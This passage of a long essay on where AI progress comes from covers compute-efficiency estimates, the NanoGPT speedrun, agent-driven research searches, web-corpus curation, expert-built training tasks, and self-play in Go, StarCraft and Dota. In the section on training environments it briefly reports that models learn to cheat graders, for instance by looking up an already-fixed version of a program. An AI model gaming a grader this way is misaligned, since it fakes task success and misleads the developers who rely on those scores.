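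Byrnes also lists better data, which he thinks has greatly improved what models can do. He adds changes that he thinks can't be measured as efficiency gains, such as training on human judgments, long reasoning before an answer, and the use of images and tools. A commenter replied that a small model with such training can match a larger one without it, so researchers could express the gain as a reduction in compute. But the size of that reduction would depend heavily on the test. It might be small for summarising a letter and very large for advanced mathematics, where a model without the training might never catch up at any practical size.

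### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a compact program for training chatbots by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) priced this at $8 per chip-hour. His own model beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a collection of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, using one machine with eight H100 chips that rents for about $24 an hour. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, he gave the time as 3.04 hours. The ratio of the costs is

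(32 × 168 × $8) / (3.04 × $24) = $43,008 / $73 ≈ 589

Karpathy rounded this to 600 and credited better hardware, software, algorithms and data, without dividing the gain among them. Byrnes suggested a division:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% | Epoch AI's trend of 30% a year, over seven years |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 25% | guess |
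| Optimisation | 2.5 | 14% | guess |
| Better data | 8 | 33% | guess |

The total is based on known chip-hours and rental prices. The hardware factor is extrapolated from an average trend, not from a direct comparison of the two machines. Byrnes offered the other three factors only as a plausible combination, and any three numbers that multiply to 100 would fit equally well.

Two estimates cited by METR (2026), one by Whitfill and one by Gundlach, cast doubt on this split. Both find that the compute needed has fallen about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since GPT-2. Over seven years that comes to between 27- and 41-fold, far more than the 5 that Byrnes gives to learning methods but close to the 40 he gives to learning methods and data together. Whitfill also estimates that training on fixed hardware became 707 times faster. After dividing by the saving in compute, a factor of about 20 remains for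 doing the same arithmetic more quickly, compared with Byrnes's 2.5. Gundlach, however, puts the whole fall in cost at only about 75-fold. These figures may not be strictly comparable with nanochat's, which depend on test scores, but they suggest that Byrnes gave optimisation too little credit.

### Amodei's multipliers

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described much faster progress in a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes. He wrote that every leading company regularly discovers "compute multipliers", meaning improvements equivalent to having more computing power. He said that gains of about 1.2-fold are frequent, gains of about twofold come sometimes, and gains of about tenfold come once in a while. In 2020 his team had estimated progress at 1.68-fold a year, and he guessed that the rate had since risen to about fourfold.

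One doubling and four small multipliers would be enough for such a year (2 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 4.1). But a tenfold multiplier has about the same effect as 13 small ones (1.2¹³ ≈ 10.7), so the small ones contribute more than the tenfold ones only if they are at least 13 times as common. Amodei did not say how common each kind is, so his account is compatible with either man's view of where most of the gain comes from.

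Byrnes could not make the fourfold rate fit his categories. Over seven years, it would multiply efficiency about 16,000-fold, and even his more cautious reading of Amodei came to at least 3,000-fold. He suspected double counting. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, but the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so the chips drop from 60% of their peak speed to 40%. Its engineers then get them back to 60%. That is a 1.5-fold improvement, but the company does only twice as much computation as it did originally. Anyone who multiplies the doubling of chips by the engineers' 1.5 would wrongly count a threefold gain. The same mistake is possible when new chips process less precise numbers faster and engineers adapt the training method to use them.

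Several commenters defended Amodei. One pointed out that he had given fourfold as the current rate, so nobody should extend it back over seven years. Byrnes reworded his post slightly, but doubted that progress had been much slower in 2020, when more of the easy improvements were still available. The commenter answered that far more researchers now work on the problem. Another commenter thought compute multipliers obviously included better data, which would remove much of the discrepancy, but Byrnes read Amodei's wording as referring to architecture and hardware.

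The commenter with the figures on chip speeds argued that Gundlach's team had tested six of the field's more than 40 innovations. Gundlach replied that his paper deliberately stopped in 2023. The same commenter noted that DeepMind's Gopher of 2021 matched two families of models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Gopher did so with about a tenth of their compute, even though it followed the inefficient Kaplan recipe. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of method from that of data.

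The charge of double counting is plausible, since the nearly constant share of peak speed shows how much engineering can go into just keeping that share from falling. But outsiders cannot tell whether the charge is correct without knowing what Anthropic includes in its multipliers.

### The speedrun, record by record

The NanoGPT speedrun publicly tracks improvements one at a time. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a model of 124 million parameters until its loss on web text falls to 3.28, and they may not change the text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) lists the records with their times. Between May 2024 and October 2025, 40 improvements cut the time from 45 minutes to 2.3 minutes. The organisers changed the timing rules after record 21, so the table compares record 22 with a later timing of record 21.

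| Speed-up from one record | Number of records | Combined speed-up | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold or more | 5 | 5.0-fold | 54% |
| 1.05- to 1.25-fold | 13 | 2.9-fold | 36% |
| Less than 1.05-fold | 22 | 1.4-fold | 10% |
| All | 40 | 19.7-fold | 100% |

No record doubled the speed. The largest brought a 1.47-fold gain, about 13% of the total, and it combined four separate changes. Two others in the top five also combined several changes. The small improvements, though the most numerous, contributed least, which fits poorly with Hanson's view, but none of the larger ones dominated either. The gains also shrank over time. The first 20 improvements made training 15 times faster, and the next 20 made it only 1.3 times faster.

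One of the top five was a new idea, an updating rule called Muon. Ordinary rules tend to change a layer mainly along a few dominant directions. Muon rescales each update so that every direction gets a step of about the same size. Doing this exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications, which add less than 2% to the training time. Its inventors worked out many of the details by trial and error in an earlier contest on image recognition. Muon made the speedrun 1.26 times faster, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models, later adopted it.

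By March 2026 there were 77 records from 36 contributors, and the time was down to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. METR classified each record with the help of an AI coding tool. The records it judged shallow or moderate contributed about 21-fold, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for deeper ideas. Techniques taken directly from elsewhere contributed 6.7-fold, adapted ones 3.0-fold and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. The contest began with a plain program, so much of the early progress was catching up with published research. Record 12, for example, came mostly from adopting a new software library, which was a shallow step for the contestant, although writing the library was not.

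Late improvements are hard to find. In May 2026, djdumpling (2026) and two fellow students at Yale tried a couple of dozen ideas to cut an 81.8-second training time by 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%. About a third of their ideas failed in the first test run. One idea sped up each step by shortening the text sequences early in training, but the software had to recompile whenever the length changed, which took more time than the idea saved. The successful change added 36 parameters that control how much each attention head repeats information the network already has. djdumpling's explanation was that an addition only has to be better than nothing, while a replacement has to beat a part that people have tuned for months.

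It is also unclear how much of the 31-fold gain would carry over to larger models. Jordan and colleagues scaled up their October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched a standard GPT-2 program for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. By then, the same methods had made the small run about 3.5 times faster.

### Letting machines look for improvements

In March 2026 Karpathy set an AI agent to improve the training of a small language model, using a system he called autoresearch. Each experiment lasted five minutes, and the agent could edit only one file (Schmid, *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*). The system kept only the changes that improved the result. In two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together shortened the training of a larger model by 11% (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). About 3% of the experiments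 succeeded, and each success was worth roughly half a percent on average, so the agent found many small changes and no large one.

Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning of models that companies had used for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and search the internet. In a later round, he told the agent to look at the speedrun for ideas. It then tried changes to the architecture as well, and cut the time to match GPT-2 from 1.8 hours to 1.65.

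A much larger search gave a similar result. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents worked for about two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the updating rule and related settings. After about 10,000 runs, they had cut the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, or 2%. They were good at tuning settings and combining published methods, but they failed to improve on the baseline when the company required every idea to be new. Prime Intellect calls its experiments a lower bound on what such agents can do.

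METR found four speedrun records credited partly to AI agents by March 2026. None was deep, but they did not look very different from recent human records. One came from an agent that noticed the software had been ignoring a setting for months. In June, a post on X, reproduced in Backlist's *@ypwang61*, claimed that an AI system from a group called Recursive_SI had achieved a further 3% improvement.

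These searches are better suited to finding small improvements than large ones, because a system that discards whatever fails to help a small model within five minutes would probably discard methods that only help at larger scale.

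## Training data as accumulated knowledge

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun may not change the training text, and Gundlach's team also kept its text fixed, so their results don't show how much developers gain from better data. Developers of commercial models change their data constantly. They collect text that people wrote for other people, pay experts to write worked examples, and build practice tasks that a program can grade. This material contains knowledge people already had, so it is an obvious candidate for the "vast mental content" that Hanson expected machines to need.

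Training data fits his definition of content fairly well, since a developer can add a million pages about medicine without redesigning the network. Yudkowsky expected his machine to read the internet too, though he thought it would need far less data than language models do. People still disagree about how much of the progress came from more and better content and how much from better ways of learning.

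### From a web crawl to a training corpus

Most open collections of training text, or corpora, start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has published snapshots of the web since 2007. A snapshot contains the code of each page, including the menus, adverts and cookie notices around the text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Hugging Face turned 96 snapshots into a corpus called FineWeb and tested the steps by training models on the results.

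The team began by extracting the main text of each page. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version, but it keeps so many menus that models trained on it did worse. Simple rules then removed adult sites, pages not in English, and pages full of repetition. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an earlier corpus whose English-only filter discarded about half of all documents.

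The next step was to remove near-copies. Comparing every pair of pages would take far too long, so the team used a shortcut called MinHash. A program lists every run of five words on a page, turns each run into a random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number. Two pages get the same smallest number with a probability equal to s, the share of their distinct runs that they have in common. The team repeated this with 112 different ways of producing the numbers, divided the results into 14 groups of eight, and counted two pages as copies if all eight numbers agreed in any group:

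probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Pages that share half their runs match about 5% of the time, pages that share three quarters match 77% of the time, and pages that share 90% almost always match.

Removing copies across all 96 snapshots barely improved the models, although the team had expected it to work best. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that the procedure kept was worse training material than the 90% it removed. The procedure started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, so it deleted older copies of pages that were still online. The remaining 2013 text had more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. Removing copies separately within each snapshot worked much better.

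The team applied further rules, such as dropping pages that contain a curly bracket (usually a sign of computer code), to produce its main corpus. It also made a smaller one, FineWeb-Edu, by training a classifier to recognise educational pages. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later corpus built on FineWeb, the classifier learned from ratings by Meta's Llama 3 model.

| Stage | Tokens left |
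|---|---|
| Extraction and basic rules | 36 trillion |
| Removing copies within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules (FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| Classifier for educational text (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

The quality of a classifier depends on its examples of good text, which builders used to choose by their own judgment. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead tested candidate text by training a nearly finished model a little longer on a mixture containing 30% of it and checking whether the model's test scores rose. Each check took about 110 hours on one graphics chip, compared with 1,200 for training a new model on 100 billion tokens. They trained their classifier on the text that passed, which included textbooks, highly rated web pages and lessons written by AI, and used it to cut FineWeb to about a trillion tokens. More recent work, such as *UltraX* (2026),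 uses small programs to edit pages as well as select them.

Developers mix web text with other sources. In one set of experiments, Wang and colleagues used 60% English text, 30% Chinese text and 10% code.

Cyc's staff wrote down facts, while the people who build these corpora choose which pages to include and let the network learn facts from them. If each of Cyc's 25 million statements counted as ten tokens, FineWeb would still be 60,000 times as large. Human judgment still shapes the corpora, though often indirectly. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, so Reddit users' votes served as the quality filter.

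These choices visibly affect the result. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) compared seven large corpora, all drawn from Common Crawl, and found that one can tell fairly reliably which one a passage came from.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, and Jerry Han, a college student, published an experiment on how much of the AI progress since 2019 came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe (the network's design and training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora ran from OpenWebText, a public collection similar to GPT-2's training data, to Ultra-FineWeb.

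They trained each of the 49 combinations once at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They also trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three runs at each point. At each budget, they tried different model sizes and used the best split of compute between parameters and text.

Patel and Han couldn't use loss to compare the corpora, because a model is best at predicting the kind of text it trained on. They instead scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They expressed the effect of each new corpus or recipe as a compute-equivalent gain over the 2019 baseline. In the table, the six-year gains for the recipe alone and the corpus alone are the totals they reported at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the joint gain is their yearly rate compounded over six years.

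| What changed | Gain per year | Gain from 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 1.24-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Corpus only | 1.51-fold | 12.0-fold |
| Both together | 1.57-fold | about 15-fold |

The gain from data was 3.24 times the gain from recipes. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

Patel and Han also tested whether a new recipe needs a new corpus to work well. They fitted the 49 scores with a formula in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points, regardless of what it is combined with. The formula explained 88% of the variation, leaving 12% for interactions and noise, so they concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. But fully independent gains in compute should multiply to about 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7), three times what they measured when both changed. Some of the gains probably overlap, although a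 gap could also appear without overlap if test scores rise unevenly with compute.

How a corpus ranks also depends on the choice of tests. Models trained on The Pile, which combined 22 sources including medical papers, patents and legal opinions, scored much worse on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText. OLMES consists of questions in ordinary English, so much of The Pile may not have helped. A corpus that does badly on OLMES might still be excellent for a model that has to read patents.

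### What might change at larger scale

The largest training runs in the experiment used about half as much compute as GPT-1 and a two-millionth as much as GPT-4. Patel and Han warned that the balance could shift in larger runs. A small model can store little, so its developers must be careful about what it learns, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that the developer of a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. They also thought many new recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory. An experiment with small models cannot show that benefit.

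Wang and colleagues report such a reversal. With 8 billion training tokens, models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on HellaSwag, the test of everyday reasoning, than models trained on the ordinary FineWeb. With 380 billion tokens, the FineWeb models did better on HellaSwag and on other tests.

But larger runs would also favor the newer corpora simply because they are bigger. OpenWebText, the old corpus, has only about 9 billion tokens. At twenty tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP already uses about 6 billion, and a run ten times larger would need about 18 billion, so it would have to repeat the text. Nobody has yet shown which effect is stronger.

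### Why the transformer can dominate one study and data another

Gundlach's team found that most of the measured gain in training efficiency came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer and from the Chinchilla correction. Patel and Han's result seems to contradict this, but it mostly measures other improvements. Their oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so they could not observe the gain from replacing the LSTM. They also found the best split between parameters and text for every combination, so the Kaplan recipe's mistake, which Chinchilla corrected, did not affect the old recipes.

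The studies also use different measures. Gundlach's team compared prediction error, while Patel and Han compared test scores. Better data might greatly improve a model's answers to school science questions while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary web text.

Both findings can therefore be true. The transformer made it worthwhile to spend huge amounts of compute on text, and once everyone was using it, choosing better text raised small models' test scores more than refining the recipe did. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho thought that better data explains the latest gains better than scale-dependent methods do, because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He added that better data could itself make returns to compute steeper, in which case nobody could neatly divide the credit between data and compute.

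### Millidge's case for data

Beren Millidge had proposed an experiment much like Patel and Han's in 2025, and said he would bet heavily on the data. He argued that when forecasters divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", much of what they call algorithmic is better data. From his experience in the field, he could name few new methods that had a large effect in recent years, apart from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He admitted that he offered no detailed evidence.

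His best example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. The two have nearly the same architecture and training method, he wrote, but Qwen3 performs vastly better because its developers gave it more data and chose data much closer to the abilities people test. He compared this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores across generations. A child whose parents have drilled them for an exam since birth will outscore an equally gifted child who has never been to school.

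This comparison also suggests that part of the gain may not reflect greater general ability. Millidge thought that Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, though he did not think such knowledge matters. If developers choose data to suit the tests, scores will rise faster than general ability. Patel and Han's result supports Millidge on the direction of the effect, but they compared only public corpora, most of them selected from the same web crawl, and did not test the AI-written exercises that he thought had made so much difference.

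### Whether choosing good data is itself an insight

In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned the division between data and algorithms. He said that the step from OpenWebText to FineWeb "is better described as an algorithmic improvement", because researchers learned which text helps by running experiments on graphics chips, without needing to pay experts to write anything.

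The history of FineWeb supports the view that, although the content of training data is human, research deserves part of the credit for using it well. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 hours of chip time, and narrowed more than fifty candidate filters to a small set. Their surprising discovery about removing copies was about how to train models, not about any subject the pages covered. They also wrote that companies treat their methods for choosing data as trade secrets, which would make little sense if only the text mattered.

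This does not mean that the research consisted of deep insights. The rule about curly brackets removed 2.8% of the tokens and helped slightly, and most of the other discoveries were similarly narrow. The closest thing to a general principle, judging text by whether it improves a model, is simple and applies to any subject, but Wang and colleagues still had to find by experiment which examples to use. When they tried to improve their classifier by training it on its own choices, only the first round helped. This pattern looks more like Hanson's account of innovation than Yudkowsky's.

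Such work may also be easier to automate than a search for deep ideas. Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that an AI could run many of these comparisons by itself, since it only has to change the data, train a model and look at the score.

### Buying knowledge from experts

Selecting from existing web pages cannot supply knowledge that nobody has written down. The web contains many finished financial models, for example, but few records of how people built them. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks, and as SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* points out, developers must build most of them from scratch, whereas pretraining could draw on the whole internet.

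An industry has grown up to supply training data written by experts. In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel wrote that training a model in each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. Data companies were advertising for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings and for consultants to write up market research. He put the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year.

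For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about the training tasks. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, a program or model that scores the attempt. The model works in an environment, such as a copy of a travel website or a spreadsheet program. A model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city for certain dates, and the grader would check its answer.

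The interviewees mostly said a task costs between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of an office program such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, so a bad task wastes more in compute than it cost to buy.

Making good tasks is hard. Models learn by comparing their successful and failed attempts, so they learn nothing from a task they always or never solve. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Models also learn to cheat the grader. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the program in which the bug is already fixed.

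Millidge called this industry a repeat of the expert systems era, when programmers tried to write experts' rules into software, as the builders of Cyc did with common sense. But experts can now supply demonstrations without stating the rules behind them, or write graders, which only requires them to recognise success. The model can then find methods that the experts did not know. Still, Millidge took the need for so much expert effort as a sign that the models lack some core ability to learn, and it made him expect general AI slightly later.

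Hanson expected serious AI projects to import one another's content, while Yudkowsky doubted that they could. The market also resembles Hanson's prediction, since suppliers now sell the same environments to several AI developers. But two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive use costs four to five times as much, and developers have begun to build more of their tasks themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret.

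### How much the experts mattered

In the August interview, Patel argued that expert data was a large part of why models had improved so much since GPT-3. Greenblatt disagreed. He thought training tasks had improved since 2024 mainly because developers had learned which tasks to build and because AI systems now do much of the building. He said that removing the last two doublings of expert data would not have made a huge difference.

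He has since made the claim more precise. If each company's spending on having people write or label individual examples had stayed at about $100 million a year, he estimates that AI progress would have been less than 25% slower. He gives three main reasons:

- Companies spend far more on researchers and on compute for experiments.
- Most labelling requires sound judgment more than rare expertise.
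- Skills seem to transfer between subjects. Anthropic does not appear to hire large numbers of mathematicians or security experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields.

Greenblatt guessed that the leading companies spend ten or twenty times as much on compute as on data. Barber and Denain collected figures that give roughly that ratio, although they come from different companies. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over a year, and OpenAI's projected research compute spending for 2026 was about $19 billion.

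Patel answered that something can be important even if it accounts for a small share of spending. Oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. He is right that spending shares cannot show what would happen if expert data disappeared. But Greenblatt was discussing slower growth in spending, and Patel's analogy does not show that a company with a tenth of the expert data would do much worse. Neither had an experiment to settle the disagreement. Greenblatt suggested comparing today's training methods, given few human examples, with 2024's methods, given a great many, and he expected today's methods to do quite well.

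Their disagreement matters for the original dispute because expert data is the most literal form of the content Hanson had in mind. If Greenblatt is right, even models that depend heavily on human writing need only a modest amount of newly bought knowledge, and most of the remaining progress comes from better methods.

### Whether the supply of knowledge will limit progress

Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that the success of language models is not a clean example of Sutton's rule that computation beats human knowledge. Sutton has said that they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Rogers thinks that synthetic data can teach a model the form of a summary or an answer to a question, but that the facts must keep coming from people. This argument is persuasive for facts about the world, but less so for mathematics and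 programming, where a computer can check whether a new answer is right.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (8 September 2026) is more optimistic about the pace of progress. It considers a future in which AI systems do AI research and improve their own methods without many more chips. More data of the same kind would then matter little, because researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment, and better methods by definition need less of it. Forethought sees two other problems, though.

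People can fairly easily raise the quality of training data to the level of the best human work, by filtering text or paying experts. To go further, an AI has to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and training on the result. A newly invented method also has no textbooks or tutorials, a problem Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written posts and programs. If an AI invented a replacement, the next model would have little to read about it, and might be worse at research on the new design than on the old one.

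Forethought expects these problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. For example, if a lack of data made three successive advances each take 50% longer, they might take 18, 9 and 4.5 months instead of 12, 6 and 3, but each would still take half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

The acceleration depends on the handicap staying about the same size at each stage. If the handicap doubled each time, from 1.5-fold to 3-fold to 6-fold, every advance would take 18 months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought argues that the handicap should not grow, because every new method starts without a literature. That argument is reasonable for the lack of textbooks but less obvious for the quality of examples, since nobody knows how hard it is to write training material far above the human level.

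Forethought is less sure about the period before AI can do this research, and thinks a shortage of suitable data could significantly delay AI reaching that point. After that, it argues, these AI researchers would meet the need for data about every job in the economy by inventing a method that learns from as few examples as a person does. A thousand people in each job could then record their work for four months, which would give about 300 years of experience per job. As evidence that such a method would work outside the laboratory, Forethought points out that the transformer, designed for text, also handles images and sound. This is a good reason to think a better learning method would be useful in many fields, but it does not show that AI researchers could find one.

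## Systems that learned without human examples

The best evidence that a machine can do without human knowledge comes from the board game Go, which people have studied for thousands of years. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described a successor called AlphaGo Zero. It started with the rules and random parameters, and learned by playing against itself, without using any human games.

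### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, whose input is the positions of the stones now and over the previous few moves. The network outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

Before every move the program looks ahead with a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest score:

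score = Q + c × P × √(simulations so far) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value the search has found after this move, P is the probability the network gave it, and c is a constant. The second part is large for moves the search has hardly tried. Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. Move A has 80 visits, a Q of 0.50 and a P of 0.6, so it scores 0.57. Move B has four visits, a Q of 0.30 and a P of 0.2, so it scores 0.70. The search tries B next, although A has looked better so far. Each simulation ends at the first position the search has not reached before. The network estimates that position's value, and the program includes the estimate in the averages of all the moves that led there.

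The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network can learn from it. After each game, training brings the network's move probabilities (p) closer to the share of visits each move received (π), and its value (v) closer to the result (z), which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

loss = (z − v)² − sum of (π × log p) + a small penalty on large parameters

If the network gave a move a 20% probability and the search spent half its simulations on that move, training raised the probability. The improved network then made the next search stronger. A new version of the network replaced the old one as the source of practice games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them.

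### The results, and what produced them

The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days. The table gives ratings from a tournament of several versions, on a scale where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

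| Program | Learned from | Hardware for play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games, then self-play | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero also beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but started from human games and kept some hand-designed inputs, so either difference could explain its loss. Silver and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training an identical network only to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Imitation alone clearly has a low ceiling in Go. It is less clear that starting from human games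 does lasting harm, since Master was not far behind.

Part of AlphaGo Zero's gain over AlphaGo Lee came from changes to the network design rather than from dropping human games. Replacing the older design with residual connections, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero's method of alternately improving its strategy and its evaluation of that strategy dates from 1960, and earlier Go programs that learned by self-play had never got beyond weak amateur level. Like the transformer, AlphaGo Zero combined known parts in a new way, with a very large effect.

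Training also took a lot of computation. At about 150 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, the first run's games add up to more than nine years of play, so DeepMind must have run over a thousand games at a time. The four chips in the table were enough to play a game with the trained system, but not to train it.

Silver's team listed the knowledge they built into the program: the rules, which the search needs to simulate moves; a scoring method; a network whose grid matches the board; and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. Starting with this knowledge, the program rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored previously unknown variations.

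### The exchange of 2017

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the result as evidence for his side. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to stop any single AI from racing ahead, but AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. Yudkowsky also pointed out that one laboratory had done this with a simple system, without components from a market of other firms. In two years, computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them, without the self-improvement on which he had based most of his case. He admitted he would have lost money betting against such speed.

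Hanson replied that AI had often made rapid progress in narrow fields. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and he considered AlphaGo Zero another simple, general tool of that kind. He expected more such tools but doubted that a few of them, combined in some obvious way, could do nearly every job in the economy. He wrote that software for broad problems is usually such a complicated mixture of simple tools that managing the complexity is the main difficulty.

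Hanson was right that Go is narrow, but a reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had improved on its predecessors because its designers removed complexity. Earlier Go programs combined hand-made patterns and rules, much as Hanson said real software has to, so the result is at least weak evidence against him.

Yudkowsky's reading extends beyond Go only if other tasks share the features that made self-play work. The rules of Go are complete, so a computer can practise on a perfect copy of the game, and every game has a winner. By contrast, nobody can simulate a patient well enough to learn which new drugs will damage the liver. If each real-world attempt took an hour, 4.9 million attempts in a row would take 560 years. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and suggested that Hanson's side could now fall back on the claim that many facts about the world are very hard to learn, even for a machine that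 gets through centuries of human learning in three days. He wanted people to write that assumption down and look for evidence against it.

Hanson must also assume that no compact method can absorb the facts people have already collected. Language models have made this doubtful. But they learn those facts from text, so they do not show that a machine can do without them.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

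The 2023 LessWrong essay that scored the debate discusses StarCraft II and Dota 2, which are more like the real world in that players act in real time and see only part of the map. According to the essay, neither DeepMind's StarCraft program nor OpenAI's Dota program could train without starting from human data, which was slight evidence for Hanson's side. The original papers support the claim about StarCraft but contradict the one about Dota.

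*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, which put it above 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning against a league of other agents, with a penalty for straying too far from human play, then took it above 99.8%. In smaller experiments on one map, the program's rating was 1,540 with every use of human data and 149 with none. A program that never acts is rated 0, and the game's easiest built-in opponent is rated 418.

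A StarCraft player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and plays thousands of steps before learning who won. A program that has learned to fight on the ground does worse at first if it builds aircraft, so it rarely discovers the long sequence of steps that makes them useful. DeepMind's 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* states that a system has "almost no chance" of finding good strategies without some prior knowledge. The smaller experiments without human examples used far less training than the final system, so they do not prove that this is impossible. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) states that reinforcement learning alone played well and needed human examples only to reach the top rank, but a rating of 149 without them suggests that it needed them much sooner.

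According to OpenAI (2018), its Dota program, OpenAI Five, began with random parameters and did not use recordings of human games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2 without human games, but people put knowledge into it in other ways. The team used its knowledge of the game to design a reward that counted gold and kills as well as victory. Fixed scripts set the order in which the program bought equipment, and it played only 17 of the game's 117 characters. When OpenAI rewarded only the final result in a simpler one-on-one version, the program learned about ten times more slowly and levelled off at a semi-professional standard. The hand-made reward therefore partly replaced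 the human games that AlphaStar learned from, because it gave the program feedback long before the end of a 45-minute game.

OpenAI Five also illustrates Hanson's point about running old methods on a larger scale. Its network was mainly an LSTM, and Berner and colleagues put its training compute at 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. That is 35 times the compute used to train GPT-2 in the same year. OpenAI had expected games this long to require fundamental advances, but found that existing algorithms worked at sufficient scale.

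### Reasoning practice for a language model

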